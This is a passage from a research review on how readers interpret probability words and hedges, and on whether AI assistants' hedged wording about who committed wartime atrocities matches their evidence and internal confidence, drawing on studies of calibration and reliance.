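Wintle and colleagues scored agreement by dividing the overlap of the two ranges by the full span they covered together. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official band is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 points out of 19, so the score is 53%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this punishes precision. Someone who reads "likely" as 60–75% has understood the directive perfectly but scores only 60%. They reanalysed the data, counting how much of the reader's own range lay inside the official one:

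| Where readers could find the range | Average agreement, Wintle and colleagues | Average agreement, Mandel and Irwin | Best estimates inside the official band, Wintle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| In brackets in the sentence | 66% | 82% | 82% |
| In a pop-up | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| In a linked table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Nowhere | 32% | 51% | 59% |

The brackets did clearly better on every measure, and the pop-up and the table did almost equally well. Much of the problem with the pop-up and the table is that many people don't look at them. Only 47% of those with the link ever clicked it, and they did so for about two sentences in eight. In the pop-up group, 46% said they had used it, although the instructions pointed it out. Even among people who used the help, agreement on the original measure rose only to 44% for the table and 49% for the pop-up. If an AI assistant linked to a glossary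 of its probability words, most users would probably ignore it.

The success of the brackets is less impressive because readers could see the answer when they said what the authors meant, and could have copied it. Even so, 18% of best estimates fell outside the band, which suggests that some people trust their own sense of a word over a printed definition, or don't read the definition.

### The drift towards 50%

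The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, defines "very likely" as more than 90%, "likely" as more than 66%, "unlikely" as less than 33% and "very unlikely" as less than 10%. David Budescu and colleagues showed Americans sentences from the panel's reports and asked what the terms meant. Wintle and colleagues report that participants' best estimates fell in the right range 21% of the time with no guide, 19% with a table of the definitions available and 30% with the range in brackets. On average, participants took "likely" to mean 54% and "unlikely" to mean 44%, a gap of ten points, although the panel's definitions put the two terms at least 33 points apart.

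Ho and colleagues found the same problem among British and Australian readers, who also had the table but gave estimates in the intended range only 27% and 25% of the time. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) adapted the panel's scale for its own work. Its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarises the research as showing that readers underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones, and that giving them the table helps only slightly.

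Average readings drift towards the middle partly because a reader can't put "almost certain" much above 97% but can easily put it at 70%, so a few loose readings shift the average. The panel's bands also invite confusion, because "likely" runs to 100% but a reader could assume it stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins. Readings became less moderate when other researchers printed both ends of each range. The directive's bands have two ends and don't overlap, which may be why Wintle's participants did so much better. They read "likely" as 73% and "unlikely" as 29%, slightly further from 50% than the midpoints of the official bands, and drifted towards 50% only on the strongest terms.

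The strongest terms matter most in claims about responsibility, because an honest writer needs them when the evidence is overwhelming but incomplete. A reader who takes "almost certainly" to mean 85% will think there is a 15% chance that the claim is wrong, when the writer meant 5% at most.

### Why "unlikely" causes more trouble

Readers agree less about negative terms than about positive ones. In Wintle's experiment, best estimates varied more for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" (a standard deviation of about 21 points) than for "likely" and "very likely" (13 points). In Mandel and Irwin's reanalysis, 55% of best estimates for "unlikely" fell inside the official band, compared with 71% for "likely".

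Wintle and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, though their experiment tested neither. The first is that a positive phrase makes people think of reasons the event would happen, while a negative one focuses them on the event not happening without saying what would happen instead. For example, "The army likely shelled the market" gives the reader one story to judge, but "The army is unlikely to have shelled the market" leaves the reader to imagine a militia, an accident or another army. The second is that people notice things that happen more than things that don't, so they get less feedback about what "unlikely" should mean.

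Readers take "unlikely" to mean 29% on average, so using it for a leading suspect at 40%, as the directive allows, also risks making them think the probability is well below that.

Two phrases can also convey the same probability but push readers in opposite directions. In an experiment by Karl Teigen and Wibecke Brun, nearly three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as endorsed one whose effect was "quite uncertain", although a control group gave the two phrases the same probabilities. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that numbers do the reverse. An assistant could therefore encourage readers to suspect an army by writing "there is some possibility that the army did it", or to drop the matter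 by writing "it is quite uncertain whether the army did it", without changing its estimate.

### Confidence heard as likelihood

*Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) found that both experts and lay people confused confidence with likelihood. If an analyst says that something is "likely" but that confidence is low, a reader should keep roughly the same best guess and allow a wider range around it, perhaps 40–90% instead of 65–75%. In the paper's two experiments, one with 481 people, including 41 intelligence analysts, and one with 624, the confidence term shifted the position of the estimate more than it changed the width of the range.

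In the al-Ahli briefing of 24 October 2023, American officials said they had "low confidence" that Islamic Jihad fired the rocket. This could mean that they thought it probable but had only second-hand recordings to go on. A reader who makes the common mistake of reading low confidence as low probability will think the officials meant that Islamic Jihad probably didn't do it.

Printing the numbers doesn't fully solve this. In two experiments, with 275 and 796 participants, Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, gave people descriptions of three overseas military operations with analysts' judgements attached. A lexicon or a range in the text improved their reading of the probability words but not of the confidence levels. Even when the ranges varied with the level of confidence, participants didn't correctly adjust the precision of their own estimates. In a third experiment, with 510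 people, explaining the source of the analyst's uncertainty brought participants' approval of an operation closer into line with the confidence level.

That result fits earlier work by Friedman and Zeckhauser, who think "confidence" covers too much. They split it into the reliability of the evidence, the range of opinions a reasonable person could hold, and how much new information might change the estimate. National security professionals recruited through the National War College took all three into account when they judged hypothetical decisions. Novices recruited online could also tell the three apart when making political forecasts. People seem able to use these ideas once someone explains them, but seem to have trouble with the word "confidence" itself.

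Friedman and Zeckhauser also describe a case in which the distinction mattered. In 2007 Michael Hayden, the CIA director, briefed President Bush about a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden was virtually certain that it belonged to a weapons programme, but nobody could find the programme's other parts, so he offered the judgement with "low confidence". Bush decided not to strike. Hayden meant that the conclusion rested on general reasoning about Syria rather than on direct evidence. That is compatible with near certainty, which would make little sense if "low confidence" meant that the estimate could easily change. Many wartime accusations have the same basis ("who else would bomb that town?"), and a writer can say so. Readers learn more from "Nobody has recovered the munition" than from "low confidence", and are much less likely to mistake it for a probability.

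### Should numbers replace the words?

The Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages to express likelihood in 1976, and its readers liked them. In 2015, it told its analysts that it "does not condone" using percentages this way. But "about 75%" means nearly the same thing to everyone, and anyone can compare it with another agency's figure or check it against the facts later.

Opponents of numerical probabilities mainly worry that a number makes a guess look scientific, so that readers give it too much weight, and that people think about uncertainty in words and make mistakes when they have to translate. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested both concerns with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. People who received numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and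 more open to gathering information, the opposite of what should happen if numbers created an illusion of rigour.

The worry about translation was better supported. When participants had to produce the estimates themselves, using numbers magnified their overconfidence, especially among the least accurate. The strongest evidence against numbers is therefore about their effect on the people who write them. This matters for an assistant, which would have to produce its own figures, though the experiments did not test whether numbers have the same effect on language models.

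Most lay people in Irwin and Mandel's experiments preferred numbers to words and the analysts were about evenly split, but most people in both groups found numbers more informative. Ulmer and colleagues note that speakers generally prefer words, while listeners prefer numbers. One reason for the speakers' preference may be that vague forecasts are hard to prove wrong. But according to *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, climate scientists have suffered from imprecise forecasts that people took to be more confident than they were. In a trial that Alan Barnes ran at a Canadian intelligence unit from 2004 to 2011, analysts wrote phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff resisted at first, fearing that the numbers would look calculated, but they got used to them.

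Mandel, Dhami and colleagues, in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, found that people reasoned more accurately with single figures than with words, but that ranges such as "0.70 to 0.80" gave them no advantage over words. This matters when an accusation depends on several claims. In the invented clinic case, a reader who sees 95%, 80% and 60% can work out that the whole chain has a probability of about 46%. That reader would have to guess if given words or broad bands.

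Mandel and Irwin warn that readers could misread the bracketed ranges that did so well. In "X likely (55–80%) shelled the market", the brackets define the word "likely", but a reader could easily take them for the analyst's margin of error in this case. The analyst's actual range might be 75–85%, which straddles two bands. Mandel and Irwin suggest dropping the words and giving only the analyst's actual range. In one of their experiments, with 1,202 people and NATO's lexicon, ranges alone and ranges combined with words both produced better agreement than words alone.

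Numbers also have weaknesses. Listeners usually treat a round figure such as 65% as approximate and one like 52% as exact, and some people have trouble understanding percentages. Broniatowski (2019) stresses in *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise* that decision makers need the gist, or essential meaning in context, because they often lack the background to interpret an analysis. "There is a 46% chance that the commanders knew" is precise, but many people will want to be told that the question is open.

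A writer can supply both, and Ho and colleagues recommend combining a phrase with a numerical range whose width reflects the particular case. This sentence pairs a probability word with a number: "Side A probably fired the missile (about 75%), but it is an open question whether its commanders knew the target was a clinic." "About" shows that the figure is approximate, and the figure applies to this claim, not to "probably" in general. The experiments give little support to the fear that readers will be overly impressed by such a figure. A more serious objection is that the writer may not have enough evidence to choose 75% over 60%.

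### From forecasts to past killings

Most of this evidence comes from forecasts and statements about the climate. A claim about who committed a massacre is closer to a hypothesis, which is already true or false. The review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* points out that people describe hypotheses as "likely" or "doubtful" but less often put numbers on them. "There is a 76% chance that A fired the missile" may therefore sound odder to readers than "There is a 76% chance of rain."

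The findings about reading habits should apply fairly well to statements about past events. People who don't open a table of definitions for a forecast about Afghanistan have no obvious reason to open one for a bombing in Gaza, and "possible" is no clearer when it describes something that has already happened. Readers should also still confuse confidence with likelihood, since that confusion is about the wording rather than when the event takes place.

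The exact numbers are less safe to apply to statements about atrocities. People assign different probabilities to the same word depending on how common and how serious the event is, and a massacre is both rare and serious. Most of Wintle's participants also had no personal stake in the sentences they read, unlike someone whose relatives were in the al-Ahli car park or whose country's army is accused of killing people there.

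After enough forecasts of "rain likely", people can also see how often it rained and adjust how they interpret the word. Disputed atrocities are fewer, and many never get an answer that both sides accept, so readers have little chance to learn how often a writer's "likely" turns out to be right.

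## Does a hedge change what people believe about the accused?

People can know roughly what "possibly" means and still ignore it. To measure how often this happens, researchers vary the wording of an AI's answer and record whether people accept it. These experiments mostly use trivia, medical questions and puzzles, so they show how people treat hedged answers from an AI in general. The evidence about accusations comes from research on headlines and gossip, and from how accused governments use hedges in the accusations against them.

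### How much a hedge lowers reliance

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answer to a trivia question when it opened with different phrases. These are some of the results:

| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely" | 84% |
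| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every figure is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too big to be chance. People relied on "most likely" as often as on "I am sure". They could only choose whether or not to rely on the answer, and someone who thinks an answer has a 75% chance of being right may sensibly go with it in a quiz. A reader deciding whether to repeat "the army most likely did it" faces the same yes-or-no choice, though repeating an accusation on those odds is harder to justify.

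Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave a similar task to people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each language pair. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in each language with the first words of an AI's answer, and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. On average, they relied on confidently worded answers 65% of the time. People tend to rely even more on plain answers that don't express a level of confidence, so "The army shelled the market" is not a neutral default for an assistant that hasn't determined how sure it is.

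The Japanese speakers relied more on answers in Japanese than in English whenever the answer expressed any confidence or doubt. This is probably because Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so a hedge is a weaker sign of how unsure they are. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, also hedged far more in Japanese, but its users discounted the hedges, which cancelled the benefit. An assistant that translates "possibly" word for word could therefore accuse an army more strongly in one language than in another. Rathi and colleagues did not test Arabic, Hebrew, Persian or Russian, which would matter more for recent wars.

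### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

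| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference compared with no hedges. But the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure, so this is weak evidence that "I'm not sure" has a larger effect than an impersonal hedge. For the answers that contained a hedge, the impersonal wording reduced agreement more, from 85% to 71%, compared with 80% to 73% for the first-person wording. The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid them.

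Participants became more accurate partly because the AI was so often wrong. If it had been right 95% of the time, random hedges that lowered agreement with it would have made participants less accurate.

The two phrases also mean different things in a claim about responsibility. "I'm not sure who bombed the school" describes the assistant's knowledge, while "It's not clear who bombed the school" describes the state of the evidence and is false if investigators have settled the question. An assistant that hasn't searched the news is usually justified in saying only the first.

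### The rest of the answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answers were right. When people read the model's ordinary explanations, they rated a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities, which users never see, were higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time.

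The researchers then made the models open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanation. Each weaker phrase lowered people's confidence. Longer explanations raised it, but didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A hedged accusation followed by three paragraphs about the brigade and its commander could therefore convince more readers than the same accusation without them.

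Detail may have the opposite effect on people who are looking for errors, though few people read news summaries that way. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 daily users of language models to highlight anything doubtful in long answers, and very specific details often made them suspicious.

Hedges can also confuse people about what position the AI is taking. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 Americans rate factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's response, which was hedged, neutral or emphatic. Detailed responses in a neutral tone changed beliefs the most. Emphatic responses strengthened or weakened people's views but were less likely to make them change sides. In 19% of cases, people moved away from the AI's position, and this was more common when the AI hedged. Some had misread the response. When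 Wu and colleagues instead measured movement from the position people thought the AI had taken, the figure fell to 12%. Some readers of "It might have been the army, though this is uncertain" could think that the AI had more or less cleared the army.

### Hedging the right claims

A hedge that makes readers believe every accusation less protects guilty suspects as well as innocent ones. A hedge is more useful if it makes readers doubt false accusations without weakening their belief in true ones.

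Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 210 people in Britain. Participants judged recorded exchanges in which an AI placed puzzle pieces according to someone's instructions. Most of them couldn't see which piece the AI had chosen, so they had to decide from its message whether to accept the move. The last column of the table applies their acceptance rates to an invented set of 100 accusations, of which 80 are true and 20 false:

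| The AI's message | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | Accusations believed, at the same rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, often vague | 79% | 78% | 63 true, 16 false |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 63 true, 11 false |
| With the description, and hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 59 true, 7 false |
| With the description, and hedges wherever the model was unsure | 60% | 50% | 48 true, 10 false |

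The third row shows how much a well-placed hedge can help, but the researchers had to know the right answers to place it. The fourth row shows what a real assistant could do. Compared with the description alone, that approach saves one innocent suspect but makes readers doubt fifteen true accusations.

The reason is that the model's uncertainty predicted its errors no better than chance on the moves in this experiment. The models that Steyvers and colleagues used had much more informative internal probabilities. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched those probabilities, people were better at judging which answers were right. So the value of an assistant's hedges depends heavily on whether they track its mistakes.

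The precise description helped without a hedge, because people could compare it with the instructions. An assistant could probably get a similar benefit by describing exactly the evidence for an accusation. For example, "Fragments at the site match a missile that only the army has" is easier to check against other reports than "the army was likely responsible".

Marking doubt in more detail is not always better. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more often, while marking it on the relations between pieces of information made them click fewer links and search the web less. Readers may have treated the marks as a substitute for checking. Splitting an accusation into its separate claims is still more accurate than hedging the whole sentence, but readers could assume that someone has already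 verified every unhedged claim.

### Naming someone in a question or a denial

People who read an accusation judge whether it is true and form an opinion of the accused. Hedges seem to affect that opinion much less than they affect the judgment of whether the accusation is true.

In *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), Daniel Wegner and colleagues had Americans read newspaper headlines about supposed political candidates and then rate the candidates. Some headlines asserted that a candidate was linked to the Mafia or to some other wrongdoing, some asked whether he was, some denied it, and some were neutral, such as an announcement that he had arrived in town. People thought worse of a candidate after reading the question than after reading the neutral headline. The denial had a similar but much weaker effect. In a second experiment, people discounted an assertion from a disreputable newspaper,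 but the newspaper's reputation made less difference to the harm done by a question.

Julia Baum and colleagues tested the word "allegedly" in two German experiments, published in 2020. They told participants about strangers' bad behaviour, such as bullying an apprentice. They stated some of it as fact and marked some as hearsay with words such as "allegedly". Participants judged the strangers about as harshly either way. The second experiment replicated this result and found the same pattern for good behaviour.

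Wegner's team found the effect of incriminating questions more than once, but that isn't an independent replication. Baum's experiments tested a related question and didn't repeat Wegner's. Neither team studied mass violence or used an AI. Participants also knew nothing else about the people they judged. Readers already have opinions about the Israeli or Russian army, so one more hedged sentence should change those opinions less. The results are more worrying for a little-known militia, or for a captain whose name appears in a single social media post.

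The denial result suggests that an assistant shouldn't clear people nobody has asked about. "There is no evidence that Captain Y was involved" helps a user who has heard the rumour, but it introduces the captain to other users in connection with a massacre.

### Tact and severity

The seriousness of an event also changes how people read a hedge about it. Ulmer and colleagues describe an experiment by Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert in which people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Bonnefon and Villejoubert attribute this to politeness. A patient who hears "You will possibly go deaf" may assume that the doctor is breaking bad news gently, and so ignore the "possibly".

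This effect has better support than the innuendo results. Elke Weber and Denis Hilton reported it in 1990, and Adam Harris and Adam Corner found it again in 2011 with environmental risks, after taking care that the severe events didn't also seem more or less common than milder ones. Harris and Corner preferred another explanation, that people lean towards the higher figure because underestimating a serious danger usually does more harm than overestimating it.

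None of these experiments was about who committed a killing, and the two explanations lead to different predictions for that case. Someone reading about a past massacre can't take precautions against it, so the consequences of underestimating it should matter less. The politeness explanation applies more easily, because readers know that diplomats and newspapers have reasons to be tactful about an accused government, and they may suspect an AI company of the same caution. If they do, they will read "X was possibly responsible for the massacre" as "X did it, but we can't say so". An assistant can reduce that risk by giving the reason for its doubt, such as "Investigators have not been able to reach the village".

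### Reading the hedge one prefers

Vague words also leave room for readers to believe what they already believed. When David Budescu and colleagues asked Americans what the climate panel's probability terms meant, the answers varied with people's views on climate change. This survey correlation doesn't prove that the views caused the interpretations. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues found stronger evidence of a causal link in 2017, when they gave people numerical ranges and asked which values within them were most probable. People tended to choose values that suited their politics, but less so when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear.

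If an AI says "the army likely did it", the army's supporters can take "likely" to mean 55% and conclude that nobody knows, while its enemies can take it to mean 80% or more and conclude that the matter is settled. Both readings can fall within the American band for "likely". Dieckmann's result suggests that replacing the word with "55–80%" would not fix this unless the assistant also gave its best estimate within the range.

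### "Highly likely"

On 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in Salisbury, England. Someone had poisoned them with Novichok, a type of nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union. They survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. This was an assassination attempt rather than an atrocity, but it led to a famous hedge about state responsibility.

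On 12 March Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that it was "highly likely that Russia was responsible". Her reasons were that British scientists had identified the agent, that Russia had produced it before and could do so again, and that Russia had a record of assassinations and regarded some defectors as legitimate targets. She said that either the Russian state had carried out the attack or it had lost control of its nerve agent, and demanded an explanation by the end of the next day. Russia gave none, and on 14 March she told Parliament that there was "no alternative conclusion" other than that the Russian state was culpable, and expelled 23 diplomats.

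Russian officials kept quoting the first version's "highly likely", in English even when they were speaking Russian, as a byword for an accusation without proof. In a BBC interview that April, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov called the phrase a new invention of British diplomacy and compared it to the trial in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the queen wants the sentence before the verdict. Officials later used the phrase to dismiss unrelated accusations against Russia.

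On the British yardstick, "highly likely" means 80 to 90%, though May did not say she meant it that way. An intelligence analyst would consider it a strong statement. When the phrase is repeated without May's reasons, it sounds like a guess. The joke also shifted the argument from the nerve agent to the prime minister's choice of words.

The accused can hedge too. Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, suggested that the poison had most likely come from one of several countries, including Britain, Sweden and the Czech Republic. A hedged theory like this carries little risk for its author, because nobody expects proof and several incompatible theories can circulate at once. President Trump's "in my opinion" likewise made it easy for him to back away from blaming Iran for Minab.

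### Would plainer wording have prevented the joke?

May's statement of 14 March was much plainer, but it didn't stop the mockery. The British government also undercut it by continuing to use the hedge. A joint statement with the United States, France and Germany on 15 March contained both "highly likely" and "no plausible alternative explanation", so people could still quote the weaker phrase.

Russia has rejected unhedged findings too. After the Litvinenko inquiry, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, mocked the report's use of "possibly" and "probably" and suggested it was an example of British humour. But Russia also denied the findings that Sir Robert Owen said he was "sure" of. In May 2018, a Dutch-led team stated without any probability word that the missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 in 2014 had come from a Russian army brigade, and Moscow denied that too. Russian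 officials turned "highly likely" into a catchphrase, but they would almost certainly have issued the same denials if the accusations had not been hedged.

Unhedged wording did more damage when it went beyond the evidence. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, told a German broadcaster that the government's laboratory at Porton Down had been "absolutely categorical" that the nerve agent came from Russia. On 3 April the laboratory's chief executive said that its scientists had identified Novichok but had not verified its precise source. The Foreign Office had deleted a tweet making the same claim as Johnson. Russian officials could point to a real contradiction, although the case against Russia had never rested on the laboratory alone. The episode fits the research that Ulmer and colleagues review, which found that confident speakers persuade people at first but lose credibility when they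 turn out to be wrong, while speakers who hedge keep more trust after a mistake.

May could have hedged only the claim that was uncertain. She could have said, "The poison was Novichok, which Russia has made before. We don't yet know whether the Russian state ordered the attack or lost control of the poison." That would have been harder to turn into a slogan, but it would also have sounded less decisive from a prime minister about to expel diplomats.

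By September 2018, prosecutors had charged two men, and May told Parliament that they were officers of Russian military intelligence. In December 2025 the public inquiry into Sturgess's death concluded that Putin had authorised the operation. May's original accusation was therefore well founded, but people kept making the joke after the uncertainty that had prompted it was gone. Nobody seems to have measured whether the joke changed what people believed about Russia's guilt, and many of those who laughed may never have been open to the accusation.

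### Protecting the innocent without helping the guilty

A hedge protects an innocent suspect best when readers can see another explanation. On the first evening after the al-Ahli hospital explosion, "Israel may have bombed the hospital" would have left most readers with only one explanation in mind. "Either an Israeli strike or a misfired Palestinian rocket could have caused the explosion, and nobody has examined the munition" would have given them two explanations and a reason to wait before blaming either side.

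If people judge a stranger almost as harshly after "allegedly" as after a plain statement, the hedge does little to protect a named individual. An assistant with thin evidence against a particular officer can instead leave out his name and describe what investigators know about the unit.

A hedge encourages denial when it expresses more doubt than the evidence supports, often because the writer chose it on the first day and never updated it. If an assistant tells a user in November that US forces "likely" struck the school in Minab, its answer reflects the evidence as of 5 March. The user can post a screenshot as proof that even an AI isn't sure. People can abuse accurate hedges in the same way, as they did May's, but an assistant can make this harder by putting the evidence in the same sentence as the probability. In Salisbury, for example, police found the highest concentration of the nerve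 agent on the Skripals' front door, and that finding is harder to mock than the phrase "highly likely".

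## Do a language model's words match what it knows?

Hedging protects innocent suspects without shielding guilty ones only if the assistant hedges where it is more likely to be wrong. Suppose an assistant writes, "The army likely shelled the market." Most readers take "likely" to mean roughly 70%, but the model may use it for some other probability, or out of habit, regardless of how sure it is. Researchers call wording faithful if its strength matches how sure the model is. Even faithful wording misleads readers if the model is poorly calibrated and far fewer than 70% of the claims it is 70% sure of are true.

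A model can have any of these faults without the others. For example, a model that is certain of a false accusation and states it without hedging is still faithful, because its wording matches its confidence.

### What models take the words to mean

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 probability terms. The models ranged from small ones that anyone can download to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered ten times per term, giving only the number. The researchers compared the results with the human averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled in 1990.

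The models ranked the terms in the same order as people and almost always agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most from people, and from one another, on "possible". The models' average estimate for that word was about 51%, compared with about 37% for people. If an assistant wrote "it is possible that the army did it" to mean an even chance, many readers would therefore infer a lower probability.

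The models also put most of the other terms somewhat higher than people did. Pairs of opposites show the size of this shift, since a term and its exact opposite should add up to 100:

| Pair of terms | Sum of people's averages | Sum of models' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely and very likely | 93 | 96 |
| Unlikely and likely | 85 | 96 |
| Improbable and probable | 84 | 91 |

So "unlikely" and "likely" are each five or six points higher on average for the models. The bands for these two terms in Directive 203 are 25 points wide, so a shift of that size would seldom take a word out of its band. The shift also depends on which people one compares the models with. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, the public's averages for the same pair were 29% and 73%, which add up to 102, so by that standard the models would be slightly too low. (Some of those participants had the official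 ranges in front of them.)

The evidence that the shift is larger for negative terms is weak, and Petridis and colleagues call it suggestive. The shift was about two points larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable", a difference that was barely significant and was no longer significant when the models had to explain their numbers.

Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent but increased the differences between models. It also produced strange mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, once gave "impossible" a 90% chance. Another small model put "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how likely anyone was to type such an odd question.

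An assistant mostly has to turn an estimate into a word. In a round-trip test of this skill, a model was given a number, chose a word to describe it, and then converted the word back to a number in a separate query. A model that always returned 50 would be off by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points, Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15. Four small models were off by more than 25. Among OpenAI's models, the error rose from 4.6 for GPT-5 to 9 for GPT-5.4 mini and 27 for GPT-5.4 nano. "Likely" may therefore reveal very little about the model's estimate when it comes from a company's cheapest model, and users may not know which model has answered them.

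Older models seem to have been further from human interpretations of probability words, although they were compared with a different survey. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of 17 terms and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's typical estimate for "likely" was 15 points away from the human one, and its estimate for "we doubt" differed by 40 points between questions in English and Chinese.

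### Likelihood is easier than confidence

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested whether nine models could express in words both how likely an event was and how certain that estimate was. They gave each model 100 simulated estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood. The estimates clustered tightly or loosely around some value. The model picked one of seven terms for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the estimate was. A score of 1 meant that stronger words always went with higher numbers and the model used the whole list.

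GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood and chose the same words every time it saw the same data. It scored 0.37 on certainty, and no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly defaulted to "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", much as American intelligence reports tend to use "moderate" confidence. Giving the models the summary figures directly didn't help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words rather than working out the statistics.

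The problem is a little smaller than the low scores suggest. Even the loosest clusters had a standard deviation of at most about seven percentage points, so a model could reasonably call all of them fairly certain. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored it against the spread of the estimates. Still, an assistant's "moderate confidence" is probably less informative than its "likely".

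### When the model disagrees with its source

Much of what an assistant writes about atrocities relays someone else's judgement. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, found that models confuse a speaker's uncertainty with their own. In one demonstration, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two similar passages in which scientists called a conclusion "probable". One conclusion was that humans are the main cause of climate change, and the headline said that scientists "conclude" this. The other was that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, and the headline said that a study "suggests" a "possible link".

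Their main experiment used sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely that it will rain today" and asked how probable *Sonia* thought rain was. The right answer doesn't depend on whether it actually rains. But when the researchers used true and false trivia statements instead, the six best models rated the speaker's certainty an average of 7 points higher for the true ones. For "possible" the difference was 49.5 points. People showed the same tendency much more weakly. A second set of 400 statements gave similar results, with differences of 6 to 17 points for nearly all the models.

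These models date from 2024, and Petridis's team tested words without any speaker or statement, so its results don't show whether newer models still have the problem. If they do, an assistant could distort an inquiry's finding without changing any facts in it. The UN mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that US forces had committed a war crime at Minab. A model whose training text made this seem improbable might write that the mission had found a "possible" war crime. The same model might write that a commission had "concluded" that Syrian forces committed one, although the commission used the same standard of proof. Readers would then think one finding was much stronger than the other.

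The assistant can mostly keep the inquiry's judgement separate from its own by copying the inquiry's phrase and explaining it. What the assistant has learned elsewhere affects how probable it thinks the finding is, and it can give that assessment in a separate sentence. Belem and colleagues show what happens when one word mixes the two judgements.

### How researchers estimate a model's uncertainty

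To find out whether "likely" reflects a model's own uncertainty, researchers need a measure of that uncertainty that doesn't depend on the word. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compares several such measures, which mostly rely on token probabilities, repeated answers or stated confidence.

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose that after "The missile came from" it assigns 70% to "side A", 20% to "side B" and 10% to everything else. The 70% is a rough measure of the model's confidence. For a longer answer, researchers combine the probabilities of its tokens. This takes little computation, but many companies don't publish the probabilities. The measure can also be misleading, because "side A", "A's army" and "government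 forces" may all refer to the same culprit and split the probability among them.

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times. Because the model picks its words partly at random, its answers vary, and they usually vary more when it is unsure. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) have a second model check whether each sentence of an answer conflicts with the other answers. If 6 of 20 further answers contradict "Side A fired the missile", the model's confidence in that sentence is 70%. This method doesn't depend on the exact phrasing, but it takes many times more computation per answer.

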